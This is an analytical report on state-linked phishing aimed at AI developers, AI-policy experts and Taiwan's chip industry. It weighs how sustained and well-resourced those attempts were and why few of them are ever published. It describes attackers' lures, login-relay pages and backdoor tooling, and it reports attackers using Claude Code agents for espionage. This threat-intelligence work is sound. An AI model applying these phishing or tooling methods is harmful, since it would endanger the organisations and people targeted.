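Other groups have approached policy experts in much the same way about different subjects. In July and August 2025, a China-aligned group called TA415 posed as the chair of the House select committee on competition with China and as the US-China Business Council. It wrote mainly to people who worked on trade, economic policy and US-China relations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

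Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) gives the House panel's account of what appears to be the same operation. The panel said suspected Chinese hackers impersonated its chair, John Moolenaar, in emails to people involved in trade negotiations. The recipients included government agencies, business groups, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government.

Greig reports that in March 2026 Cisco Talos investigated a similar phishing campaign against academics, think tanks and civil society groups in Taiwan's policy community. Talos later found 16 affected or targeted organisations in eight countries, with about 350 compromised computers and other devices. The lures included news about the Trump administration, legislative documents and invitations that imitated real events. Nothing in Greig's account suggests that the attackers were particularly interested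 in AI.

TA419 may have chosen these experts more for their work on policy than for their work on AI. Proofpoint told Reuters that the group's choice of targets suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". Stan reports this as an interest in policy rather than a desire to steal technology. Leaving out "alone" rules out theft as a motive, which Proofpoint did not do.

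Emails from a think tank could show which restrictions officials were considering and how seriously. That would help a government prepare for new export controls, even if the emails contained nothing about how to build a model.

### The phishing of Taiwan's chip industry

Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* reports that three Chinese state-sponsored groups phished organisations in or around Taiwan's chip industry between March and June 2025, most likely for espionage. According to Taipei Times (2025), they targeted about 15 to 20 organisations, from small businesses to large global companies, including at least one US-headquartered international bank. *Phish and Chips* also describes an earlier approach by a fourth group.

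| Group | When | Who received the messages | Lure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK_COLTCENTURY | October 2024 | Legal staff at a Taiwanese chip organisation | A harmless opening message | Probably a trojan, if the recipient engaged |
| UNK_SPARKYCARP | November 2024 and March 2025 | One Taiwanese chip company | In March, a warning about login security | In March, a fake page that relayed the login |
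| UNK_DROPPITCH | April and May 2025 | Investment analysts who covered Taiwanese chips and technology | A proposal from an invented investment firm | A backdoor |
| UNK_FISTBUMP | May and June 2025 | Recruiters and personnel staff at chip manufacturers, testers and suppliers | A graduate student's job application | A commercial hacking tool or a custom backdoor |

Each lure suited the recipient's job. Recruiters have to open applications from strangers, and UNK_FISTBUMP made its applications more convincing by sending them from compromised accounts at Taiwanese universities. Investment analysts often hear from other firms, so UNK_DROPPITCH posed as a fictitious firm seeking to collaborate. SweetSpecter's complaint about a broken ChatGPT feature was also suited to its recipients' jobs.

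The groups also changed their tools. UNK_FISTBUMP first installed Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation program that real attackers also use. In late May it moved to Voldemort, a custom backdoor that received commands through Google Sheets, where the traffic could pass for ordinary office work. One archive from that period contained both programs, each with its own shortcut file and decoy document.

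UNK_DROPPITCH replaced its backdoor with a cruder program that let the operators type commands on the infected computer. The program regularly treated its own status messages as commands, and Proofpoint saw typing mistakes that suggested a person was entering commands by hand. If a target seemed interesting, the operators installed a legitimate remote management tool from Intel. Some of the malware therefore ran, but Proofpoint doesn't say how many organisations it affected, and researchers sometimes run malware on decoy computers to watch what the operators do.

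Of these groups, UNK_SPARKYCARP came closest to making a sustained attempt on one organisation, because it targeted the same company twice, four months apart. For the others, Proofpoint describes several campaigns against an industry but doesn't say whether any company was targeted more than once. It also doesn't say that the changes of tool came after failed attempts.

### Who was behind the chip emails

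Proofpoint calls the groups state-sponsored in its main findings and, more cautiously, "China-aligned" in most of the report. It treats UNK_FISTBUMP and TA415 as separate groups, although TA415 was the only group it had previously seen use Voldemort and had also phished Taiwanese chip companies from compromised university accounts. Proofpoint separated them because UNK_FISTBUMP loaded Cobalt Strike and ran its servers in ways that were unusual for TA415, and because Chinese espionage groups often share custom tools.

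One technical clue about UNK_DROPPITCH was a security certificate on one of its servers. Researchers had previously seen the same certificate on servers controlling custom malware used by Chinese state hackers. Proofpoint couldn't tell whether the groups shared malware that came with the certificate or got their servers from the same supplier. Either explanation would link UNK_DROPPITCH to Chinese state hacking more directly than its choice of targets does, but neither would show who employs the group.

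According to OpenAI, the operators whose ChatGPT accounts overlapped with Proofpoint's UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity's UTA0388 targeted American universities and think tanks as well as Taiwan's chip industry. Proofpoint had independently found that UNK_DROPPITCH used several related servers against American academic and think tank organisations in June 2025. This makes it more likely that the companies saw parts of the same activity, though the overlap doesn't mean UTA0388 sent every email Proofpoint attributed to UNK_DROPPITCH.

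It also suggests that chips and policy were part of the same assignment for this group. Analysts who cover Taiwanese chip companies and academics who study American policy can both help a government understand how export controls will affect its chip supply.

### Policy, chips and models compared

Proofpoint has published cases in which the likely objects were AI policy, the chip supply chain and AI technology itself.

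| Likely object | Group and date | Published scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | TA419, July 2026 | Fewer than 10 people at a handful of organisations |
| Chip supply chain | Three groups, March to June 2025 | About 15 to 20 organisations |
| AI model technology | SweetSpecter, May 2024 | Fewer than 10 people connected to one AI developer |

There are many more companies in and around the chip industry than leading AI developers, and even a determined effort to phish every leading developer might not reach 15 organisations. So the number of organisations targeted doesn't show that Chinese intelligence cares most about chips and least about models.

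All three figures come from Proofpoint, so comparing them doesn't mix different security companies' views. But Proofpoint sees only its own customers, and outsiders don't know how many of them are AI developers, chip companies or think tanks. If few AI developers buy its email filtering, it would see few attempts on their staff, however many there were. Each figure also covers only what Proofpoint chose to publish.

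Phishing data may also misrepresent what the most capable groups want. Proofpoint says many established Chinese groups have moved towards breaking in through edge devices, the equipment that connects a company's network to the internet, while newer groups have taken up phishing. If a state assigned its best hackers to AI developers and its newer groups to recruiters at chip companies, Proofpoint's phishing data would make chips look like the higher priority.

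Proofpoint attributes TA419 to China partly because its targets fit Chinese priorities, so those targets are not fully independent evidence of what China's priorities are.

The small number of people targeted doesn't imply a lack of interest, since an attacker who wants to know what a few experts are saying about export controls has little reason to write to hundreds of people. In 2024 Axios called it rare for a phishing campaign to be as precise and limited as SweetSpecter's, and TA419's July campaign was about as narrow.

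The comparison is better evidence that the phishers are interested in much more than model technology. An intelligence service that wants to follow American AI can learn from people who write the rules or track the supply of chips, and some of them probably have weaker security than a leading AI developer.

Changes over time in one company's data are also more informative than totals for different industries. Proofpoint had directly observed only sporadic targeting of the chip industry before March 2025, then saw several groups target it within months. Tech Wire Asia (2025) quotes Kelly as saying that Proofpoint had never seen some of the targets attacked before. New customers could explain part of the increase, but TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, also reported more malicious emails to chip companies. It said the attacks were not yet pervasive, according to TVBS News.

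## Do the attempts amount to a sustained, well-resourced campaign?

Probably not, judging by the published evidence. The attackers chose their targets carefully, but nobody has published details of a sustained or expensive attempt to phish an AI company's staff. Some people who cite the SweetSpecter emails have nevertheless described them in terms that suggest one:

- In May 2024, Infosecurity Magazine's *SugarGh0st RAT Variant Used in Targeted AI Industry Attacks* called the emails "a sophisticated cyber campaign".
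- The same month, Axios described the phishing as "ongoing" and AI operators as "prime targets".
- On 16 April 2026, Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that a Chinese group "has been attempting to cyber-attack OpenAI" with "highly personalized, deceptive emails". Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. His only source for this is OpenAI's October 2024 report.

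Mahmood calls the group "Diplomatic Specter", a name he probably took from the Unit 42 study that OpenAI's report links to. That study is about a long spying operation against governments, so readers who look up the name may assume that the attempt on OpenAI was equally persistent.

### Five tests

Five questions help to check claims like these:

- Choice of target: did the attackers pick these people or this organisation, or would anyone have done?
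- Repetition: did they return to the same organisation over a period of months?
- Change of method: did they try something different after failing?
- Cost: how much did their tools and preparation require?
- Object: is there evidence of what they wanted?

An attempt counts as sustained if the attackers both repeated it and changed their method. Whether it counts as well-resourced depends on its cost. The table applies these tests to three phishing cases and to the axios compromise, in which North Korean malware ran inside OpenAI. The cost ratings are rough judgements based on the published details.

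| | SweetSpecter, May 2024 | TA419, 2026 | Chip-industry phishing, 2024–25 | axios compromise, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Chosen: fewer than 10 people connected to one AI developer | Chosen: fewer than 10 people in July, including AI policy experts | Chosen: lures suited the recipients' jobs | Not chosen: anyone who installed the package |
| Repetition | One known wave | Emails in February and July, but perhaps to different organisations | One company twice, four months apart | None known against OpenAI |
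| Change of method after failure | None reported | New false identities, perhaps unrelated to failure | New tools, perhaps unrelated to failure | None reported |
| Cost | Low | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Object | Probably information about generative AI, inferred from the recipients and the lure | Probably information about policy, inferred from the recipients and the lures | Probably information about the chip industry, inferred from the recipients | Probably cryptocurrency, inferred from the group's record |

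The axios attackers probably put more resources into their attack than SweetSpecter put into its emails. Their attack also got further into an AI developer than any other case, but they weren't targeting OpenAI, and their case has the least evidence of interest in AI.

Change of method is the hardest test for an outsider to apply. A sender who gets no reply may not know whether a filter stopped the email or the recipient ignored it, and so may not realise that the method needs changing. SweetSpecter wrote to both work and personal addresses. If it tried the personal ones only after the work ones failed, it changed its method, though not over a period of months. Neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI says which came first, and the senders may have used every address they could find.

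Other signs also suggest that the group didn't adapt much. In June 2024, seven months after its first post on SugarGh0st, Cisco Talos reported that the operators were still using old control domains alongside new ones. Proofpoint reported that the copy of SugarGh0st in the May emails had the internal version number 2024.2. If that means February 2024, the operators seem more likely to have reused a copy they already had than to have spent three months preparing to email OpenAI's staff, since neither Talos nor Proofpoint reports anything in the malware itself that was specific to OpenAI.

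A failed attempt also provides little evidence of what the attackers wanted, because they never get to search for it. Even a very determined attacker would leave few signs of their goal if a filter stopped every message.

The Russian espionage operator in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran a much larger campaign. It had two families of Windows malware, a kit for breaking into phones and a phishing platform that imitated government organisations. It scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies. To reach some of its targets indirectly, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. It also exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts, which is direct evidence of what it was after.

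Nothing published about SweetSpecter's attempt on OpenAI comes close to what Anthropic reported about the Russian operator. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because Anthropic could observe the operator's activity through its use of Claude, while Proofpoint saw only some emails and the malware attached to them.

### What untargeted phishing looks like

An AI company can receive an AI-themed phishing message without having been targeted. From 20 to 22 April 2026, Microsoft observed a phishing campaign that imitated Anthropic and reached more than 2,000 organisations. The emails told recipients that they had violated the rules for using Claude and should fill in the attached appeal form. A link in the form led through a Cloudflare check to pages with Claude branding. The last page was offline by the time Microsoft examined it, but Microsoft thinks it was probably a fake Microsoft login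 that captured the victim's session.

Microsoft counted organisations, while Proofpoint counted individuals, fewer than 10 for SweetSpecter, so the real difference is even larger than the difference between the two figures.

Some of the Claude emails may well have gone to AI companies, since 56% of the targeting was in information technology and 62% was in the United States. The senders seem to have wanted anyone who might worry about losing access to Claude. But an AI-themed email that tries to steal an AI company employee's work login looks a lot like a state-linked attempt on AI staff. Other campaigns of this kind were even larger. In one ChatGPT billing scam, Microsoft saw as many as 100,000 emails sent in a day.

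The bulk campaign suggests that ordinary phishers were already using TA419's basic technique three months before its July emails. Those emails led to a similar series of pages: a Cloudflare check, a page with familiar branding and a relay to Microsoft's real login. Malpedia, the malware catalogue, also tags Proofpoint's report on TA419 with Evilginx, a freely available tool for relaying logins. TA419 had added some features of its own, but it differed mainly in the work it put into finding the right people and impersonating someone they would want to hear from.

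Expensive tools are not evidence that an attacker chose a particular victim, because bulk attackers can also spend a lot on them. Microsoft describes a criminal group, Storm-3075, whose malware carried a fraudulently obtained digital signature to make it look trustworthy. Microsoft says such signatures are expensive but can be worth the money for someone hoping to infect tens or hundreds of thousands of computers. One run of the group's malicious advertising in March 2026 targeted more than 66,000 devices, most of them probably home computers.

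### Scoring the "some problems.zip" email

The Targeted Threat Index offers a more systematic way to judge a single email. Hardy and colleagues developed it for their study of emails to civil society organisations, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2014. They multiply a score for how well the sender has tailored the message by a score for the malware's technical sophistication:

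**tailoring (0 to 5) × technical sophistication (1 to 2) = index score (0 to 10)**

The tailoring scale has six levels.

| Score | Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not targeted | The recipient isn't a specific target, and the content isn't relevant to them. |
| 1 | Targeted, not customised | The recipient is a specific target, but the content is irrelevant or obviously false. The sender doesn't claim to be a real person or organisation. |
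| 2 | Targeted, poorly customised | The content is generally relevant but looks questionable, for example because of bad spelling. The sender may claim to be a real person or organisation. |
| 3 | Targeted, customised | The content is relevant, and the recipient can check it elsewhere. The sender claims to be a real person or organisation. |
| 4 | Targeted, personalised | The message also addresses or mentions the recipient or their organisation by name. |
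| 5 | Targeted, highly personalised | The message also refers to confidential or sensitive information that directly concerns the recipient. |

One email that scored 1 in the study had the subject "Invitation", an attachment and the words "Please reply". In an email that scored 4, the sender posed as a China scholar at the Brookings Institution and asked the director of a Tibetan group to correct a list. An email that scored 5 appeared to come from a group's funder and mentioned a meeting that the two had planned but not made public.

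The technical score depends on how well the malware hides from security software and analysts:

- 1: no protection.
- 1.25: one simple method, such as packing the program with a publicly available tool.
- 1.5: several simple methods that require some low-level knowledge. This includes malware that decrypts its main code only in memory.
- 1.75: simple methods and at least one advanced method, such as a rootkit, which hides the malware deep in the operating system.
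- 2: several advanced methods, clearly the work of a professional software team.

The following scores for SweetSpecter's email are this reference's own. Hardy and colleagues did not score it, and neither did OpenAI or Proofpoint.

For tailoring, the email falls between 2 and 3. The recipients were specific targets, and the subject was highly relevant because people connected with OpenAI could easily expect to hear about problems with ChatGPT. But a 3 requires the sender to claim to be a real person or organisation, and neither company reports that this happened. The sender posed as an ordinary user with a free email account, so a strict scorer would give the email a 2. A more generous scorer could give it a 3 because the story was plausible and the decoy document contained realistic error messages.

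A score of 4 would be hard to justify from the public evidence. OpenAI published only a redacted image of the email, and neither company says whether the email addressed recipients by name. Even if it did, the sender's story would still have no real person or organisation behind it. A score of 5 would require the senders to have had confidential information, and nothing suggests that they did.

The technical score is probably 1.5. According to Proofpoint, SugarGh0st arrived encrypted and compressed inside a script, which used several stages of code to unpack it. A scorer who counted this as one simple form of packing could choose 1.25. Neither company reports a rootkit or anything else that would justify 1.75.

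Multiplying a tailoring score of 2 by a technical score of 1.5 gives 3. Reasonable scorers could go as low as 2.5 (2 × 1.25) or as high as 4.5 (3 × 1.5). Most of the disagreement would be about tailoring, because a one-point change there affects the result more than choosing between 1.25 and 1.5 for the technical score.

A total of 3 is unremarkable, equal to the study's highest score for an email carrying Poison Ivy, a widely available trojan. Two malware families reached the study's top score of 6.25, and one was a version of Gh0st RAT, the parent of SugarGh0st. That version's technical score was only 1.25, so the email carrying it must have scored 5 for tailoring. SweetSpecter could have scored much higher with SugarGh0st if it had known something private about its targets.

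Hardy and colleagues gave FinFisher, a commercial spying program, the maximum technical score of 2, but the email that carried it to activists from Bahrain was poorly tailored and also scored 2, for an overall score of 4. An old trojan sent with a careful lure can therefore score higher than expensive spyware sent with a careless one.

TA419 would probably score higher than SweetSpecter on tailoring. It impersonated real people whom policy experts would know, which would earn a 3, or a 4 if the emails also addressed recipients by name. Its fake login page is hard to score on the technical scale, because that scale is for malware.

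The index is also limited as a measure of resources because it ignores the software flaw an attacker uses to get in. An email that exploited an unknown browser flaw would score no higher for it. The index rates one email at a time, so it can't show persistence. In the original study, five people scored the emails with a shared code book and regular checks on whether they agreed. A score without those checks is less reliable, which is another reason to trust the range more than the exact figure.

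### Capable attackers use cheap tools too

The main objection to judging attackers by the cost of their tools is that a capable intelligence service will use cheap ones when they are good enough. Midnight Blizzard, for example, got into Microsoft by guessing a password. Such a service has little reason to use an unknown software flaw on someone who might open an ordinary attachment, and each use risks revealing the flaw to defenders, who can then fix it.

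Proofpoint likewise wrote of SweetSpecter that operators of highly targeted phishing may rely on commodity tools to get in. A campaign can also go on for years with simple malware. In the study by Hardy and colleagues, one Tibetan human rights group with no more than 20 employees submitted 365 suspicious emails, the oldest from 2009. Some may have been ordinary spam, and different attackers may have sent them, but Hardy and colleagues describe the group as persistently targeted. Most of the malware across the study was simple, with a technical score of 1 or 1.25.

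The objection is right. Expensive tools are evidence that an attacker has resources, but cheap tools don't show that it lacks them. SweetSpecter could be a small contractor, or part of a large intelligence service that didn't think OpenAI's staff were worth more effort in May 2024.

A well-resourced attacker might send a simple email, but a poorly resourced one would too, so the email doesn't show that SweetSpecter was well-resourced. Showing that would take positive evidence, such as a second attempt with better tools after the first one failed. An attacker with plenty of resources and a strong interest in OpenAI would have had good reason to make a second attempt.

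A link to a state doesn't show that an attempt was well resourced either, since large organisations also do small, cheap things. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees* could suggest that a government had put its resources behind the emails, but even proof that a Chinese agency sent them wouldn't show how much it spent.

### What AI does to the cost test

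AI has weakened the test further. Anthropic said in September 2026 that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. It cited an activist with stolen access keys, criminals working for money and the Russian espionage operator. Each attacked many victims in ways that Anthropic said would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

Some of Anthropic's other research suggests the same. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score based on the person's threat profile, how much Claude had contributed and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), and the number of attack techniques correlated only weakly with the overall score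 (r = 0.27). Spear phishing was about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk users.

The typical account in the study used Claude for 16 attack techniques. Guru and colleagues note that five years earlier, such a range might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation. They gave the maximum risk score to a suspected state-sponsored group that used 30 techniques, but several low-risk users used more. The group had connected open-source hacking tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that the group's system split complex attacks into small tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. This coordination set the group apart more than its individual tools did.

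This is evidence that skill is a poor guide to danger, since the risk score measures how worrying someone's use of AI is. It is weaker evidence about identity, because Guru and colleagues didn't test whether skill distinguishes state hackers from criminals. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 may not be typical even of the accounts Anthropic banned.

Anthropic's claim also matters less for SweetSpecter than for more recent cases. OpenAI found no sign that its models had given the group new capabilities in 2024. CyberScoop reported that accounts linked to China had used OpenAI's tools to write the phishing emails to OpenAI's staff, though OpenAI's case study doesn't say this. If CyberScoop's report is right, even writing the emails might have taken almost no effort.

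Even the use of an unknown software flaw doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker has a large team. In September 2026, Proofpoint reported that several state-aligned groups had quickly adopted the same new attack method, which used unknown flaws in Chrome and Windows. At least some of these groups probably hadn't found the flaws themselves.

The effort behind an attempt can still indicate an attacker's resources when the attempt required something AI can't simply generate. An attacker who mentions a private meeting in an email has to learn about it first, often by breaking into someone else's account. UNK_FISTBUMP had to take over real university accounts before it could send job applications from them. AI can help with such break-ins, but they still require victims and leave evidence that investigators can find. Neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI reports that SweetSpecter did anything like this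 before emailing OpenAI's staff.

### RAND's levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights offers another way to estimate cost, using a five-level scale of attack operations. The second level is a lone professional with $10,000. The third covers criminal syndicates and insiders, with roughly ten professionals, several months and $1 million. The fourth is a standard operation by a leading state hacking organisation, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. The fifth covers billion-dollar operations.

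Everything publicly known about SweetSpecter's May emails would fit within the second level. The malware already existed, and the new work was writing a short message and a fake list of errors, setting up a server, and finding fewer than 10 addresses, most of which were probably public. One capable person could have done all this in a few weeks.

RAND's figures are for a single operation, so they shouldn't include what a group has done elsewhere. On that basis, the emails seem to have required at least second-level resources. The group may have had far more available, and as a whole it looks more like the third level, given its second trojan and its apparent targets in several governments.

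TA419's July emails could also fit the second level. The axios compromise seems more likely to fit the third, because the attackers reused a custom trojan and an established network of servers, though one skilled person might have managed it.

None of these operations needed the resources of RAND's fourth level, although a state may have been behind all of them. Even though the published attacks looked cheap, defenders would be unwise to prepare only for attacks that cost $10,000.

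### How the claims hold up

Infosecurity Magazine's claim that the campaign was "sophisticated" is unsupported. The magazine based its article on a post in which Proofpoint wrote that the campaigns "do not leverage technically sophisticated malware or attack chains". Proofpoint also called them "extremely targeted", which may be what the magazine meant, and choosing fewer than 10 suitable people does take some care. But most readers will take a "sophisticated cyber campaign" to mean advanced hacking, and the email's index score of about 3 out of 10 doesn't support that description either.

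It is unclear whether AI operators had become "prime targets", as Axios claimed. The claim is plausible because AI developers have secrets that other countries want, but the new evidence in the article was a single campaign by a group that had mostly targeted other kinds of organisation. Axios's description of the phishing as "ongoing" is unsupported, since Proofpoint reported one campaign that month and didn't say it was continuing.

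Later figures don't settle whether AI companies are prime targets. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found China-linked hackers responsible for more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. Because this figure describes who attacks technology companies in general, it doesn't show whether AI developers face more attacks than chip designers or cloud providers. That comparison would require comparable counts for each kind of company, including failed attempts.

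OpenAI's report supports Mahmood's testimony that Chinese hackers have targeted an American AI developer, if the word "suspected" is added. It doesn't support his claim that the group "has been attempting" to attack OpenAI, which in April 2026 sounded like a continuing effort. The report describes emails that OpenAI learned about in May 2024, almost two years before the hearing.

The published details also don't support Mahmood's description of the emails as "highly personalized", even in the ordinary sense of the words. They show an email written for people connected with ChatGPT, and nothing written for one particular person. On Hardy and colleagues' scale, which Mahmood wasn't using, the same words mean that the sender used confidential information.

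Mahmood also writes that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading AI models, citing a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The published phishing cases neither confirm this nor rule it out. None of them ended with anyone taking model weights, but if such thefts have happened, some may have begun with a phishing email.

Mahmood's broader argument, that China is running a campaign to obtain American AI technology, doesn't depend much on the emails to OpenAI's staff. He also cites distillation and the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. Ding didn't need to phish anyone because he already worked at Google. The emails are Mahmood's only specific example of hackers trying to break into an AI developer, so that part of his argument rests on one attempt that took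 few resources and probably failed.

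## What can be inferred from how few attempts are published?

We can infer little from the small number of published attempts unless companies publish a fairly large share of the attempts on their staff. There has been one well-documented case since 2024, which is about what an outsider would expect either if state-linked groups rarely phished AI developers or if they did it often and the developers almost never said so. To tell which is true, we would need to know how likely any one attempt is to become public, which nobody seems to have measured. The available evidence suggests the chance is low, especially when the attackers get in.

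### How an attempt drops out of sight

Somebody has to notice an attempt before it can be published. A mail filter can delete a malicious email before anyone sees it, and a recipient who finds a message odd may simply delete it. OpenAI apparently needed an outside tip to learn of the SweetSpecter campaign. A successful attack may be even harder to notice, because a spy reading someone's mail will try not to disturb anything.

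An employer can easily miss malicious messages sent to personal accounts because it relies on staff to report them. The mail provider may catch a message but may not know where the account holder works. Suppose a group sends malware to the private addresses of eight engineers at one company, spread across three providers. Each provider sees two or three bad emails to apparently unrelated customers, and the employer sees nothing. Someone has to look up the recipients to discover that they are colleagues, which is roughly what Proofpoint did with SweetSpecter's targets.

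Someone then has to connect the attempt to a state. A filter may record only that an attachment contained a known trojan. Finding out who sent the email takes skilled work, and a busy security team has little reason to investigate one that was blocked. If the team files it as ordinary malware, it won't be counted as a state-linked attempt, even if an intelligence service sent it.

A company that gets this far can still have good reasons to say nothing. The police may ask it to wait, or its lawyers may worry about how a statement would read in a lawsuit. Its analysts may want to keep watching the attackers' servers, which the attackers will probably abandon once they know someone has found them. Publishing could also hurt business, since customers may remember the attempt but not that it failed.

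Even when a company publishes something about an attempt, it may leave out too much for outsiders to count the case. OpenAI, for example, mentioned spear phishing in March 2025 but gave no date or actor.

### Why failures are easier to publish

When a company blocks an attempt, it can announce that its defences worked, and it has no stolen data to explain to customers. After a successful intrusion, a company may need months to work out what the attackers took, and announcing the intrusion can lead to lawsuits and questions about its security.

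The failure of SweetSpecter's attempt is therefore weak evidence of how often such attempts fail. If companies published only the attempts they blocked, every published attempt would be a failure, even if half of all attempts succeeded.

Companies do disclose some successful intrusions, particularly when their users need to act. After the axios malware ran in OpenAI's signing job, users had to update their Mac apps, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident private. If a phisher spent a month reading a researcher's email, users wouldn't need to do anything, and the company would have less reason to disclose it.

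### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

OpenAI kept one successful intrusion from the public for more than a year. In early 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times revealed this on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident, who said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI. The Star also ran the story, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

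OpenAI executives told employees about the incident at a company meeting in April 2023. According to the same two people, the executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, since they took the hacker for a private individual and knew of no link to another country's government. OpenAI didn't report the break-in to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

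No report has linked this breach to a state, and the Times didn't explain how the hacker got in, so it may not have involved phishing. But the executives' first reason for silence could also apply to state-linked phishing. It would let a company keep quiet about any theft of research that left customer data alone, and research is probably what a state-linked phisher would want most. If SweetSpecter had copied training notes from an engineer's mailbox, the same reasoning would have favoured silence.

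OpenAI may well have been right that the hacker was a private individual, and it presumably had evidence that the Times did not see. But a hacker working for a state would have good reason to look like a private individual. OpenAI didn't ask the FBI, which might have been able to check.

The breach became public through a dispute inside OpenAI. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said that the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to it. He alluded to the breach on a podcast, and the Times then published the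 details. Fortune (2024) credits the Times for its account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The forum break-in and the SweetSpecter case don't show whether OpenAI's disclosure policy has become more open. OpenAI published the SweetSpecter case in October 2024, three months after the Times story, but that attempt had apparently failed, which made it much easier to publish than the break-in.

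### What security companies choose to publish

Security companies also leave some threats out of their public reports. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay analysed 700 public reports on targeted digital threats from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and campaign groups, and only 22 made such threats their main subject. When the commercial reports attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent reports attributed more campaigns to other governments, such as Ethiopia's and Mexico's, than to those three combined.

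A low share of reports doesn't prove bias, because hackers might rarely attack civil society, so the study also looked at individual groups, including APT28, part of Russian military intelligence. Citizen Lab had found that 21% of the targets in one of APT28's phishing campaigns were in civil society, almost as many as the 24% in government. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. Only nine mentioned its phishing for passwords, and most focused on its more sophisticated methods.

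Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute this to how security companies make money. They describe the free reports as mainly marketing, while paying subscribers get fuller ones. A company will therefore prefer cases with an unusual method, a victim that resembles its best customers, and an attacker its audience already fears. A researcher at one prominent company told them that a case needs "something unique" to get into a public report.

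A state-linked attempt on a leading AI developer would rate highly on two of these three criteria, because the victim is rich and famous and many American readers already worry about Chinese hackers. A security company that saw such an attempt would have good reason to publish it, and could leave out the victim's name as Proofpoint did. The shortage of reports from security companies is therefore somewhat better evidence that there have been few attempts than the shortage of reports from AI developers is.

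The method makes publication less likely, though. The victim was probably the most unusual thing about the SweetSpecter case, and a security company might not write about a second campaign of the same kind.

The study can't be used to estimate how much activity goes unreported. Its data ends in 2018, it doesn't examine AI companies, and it has no complete count of attacks to compare the reports with. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that "a significant chunk of activity" is absent from public reports, which indicates the direction of the bias but not its size. Some attempts may also be published without being attributed to a state. Commercial reports attributed operations to a particular state with reasonable confidence in only 49% of cases. According to the study, companies often avoid firm statements because accusing a government is risky.

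### The incentives to exaggerate

Frightened customers buy more protection, so security companies have an incentive to exaggerate threats. Maschmeyer and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies doing this to increase sales.

AI developers may benefit from being seen as targets of espionage. If foreign spies want a company's research, investors may conclude that the research is valuable. The company can also argue more easily for tighter export controls, or against releasing powerful models for anyone to download. A blocked attempt is especially useful because it makes the company look both valuable and well defended.

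That incentive makes the shortage of published cases slightly more informative. A developer with a dozen well-attributed, blocked attempts would have had something to gain from publishing a few of them. Developers that published none may have had no such cases, or may have thought the benefits of silence were greater.

Some warnings have little to do with actual attempts. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that states, state-sponsored hackers and insiders could gain access to its data, and that people might apply for jobs under false identities to get it. These warnings are very weak evidence that anyone has tried, because companies commonly disclose a long list of risks before selling shares, as CBS News also notes. NDTV Profit's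 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing cites one real case, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets, but this was not an attempt on Anthropic's staff.

The incentives to exaggerate and to stay silent don't cancel out, because exaggeration mostly affects how a company describes the attempts it publishes, while silence affects whether outsiders hear of an attempt at all. The public could easily hear of too few attempts and get an exaggerated account of each one.

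### What AI developers have to report

Compulsory reporting could make the published numbers more meaningful. But three of the main new sets of rules for AI developers, in California, New York and the European Union, don't require a company to report a phishing attempt that simply failed.

| Rules | Security incidents that developers must report | Deadline | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Access to, changes to or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days | Not covered |
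| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | Not covered |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches in which the developer's model was involved, including theft of weights | 5 days | Only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident |

The American reporting thresholds are very high. Under *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy of the text, the theft of a complete frontier model through a phished account would not alone require a report unless it led to death or injury. The law also requires reports when a "catastrophic risk" causes harm, and its definition of that term includes property losses of more than $1 billion. Those losses count only if they result from particular things a model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so the theft of weights worth $1 billion would not by itself meet the definition.

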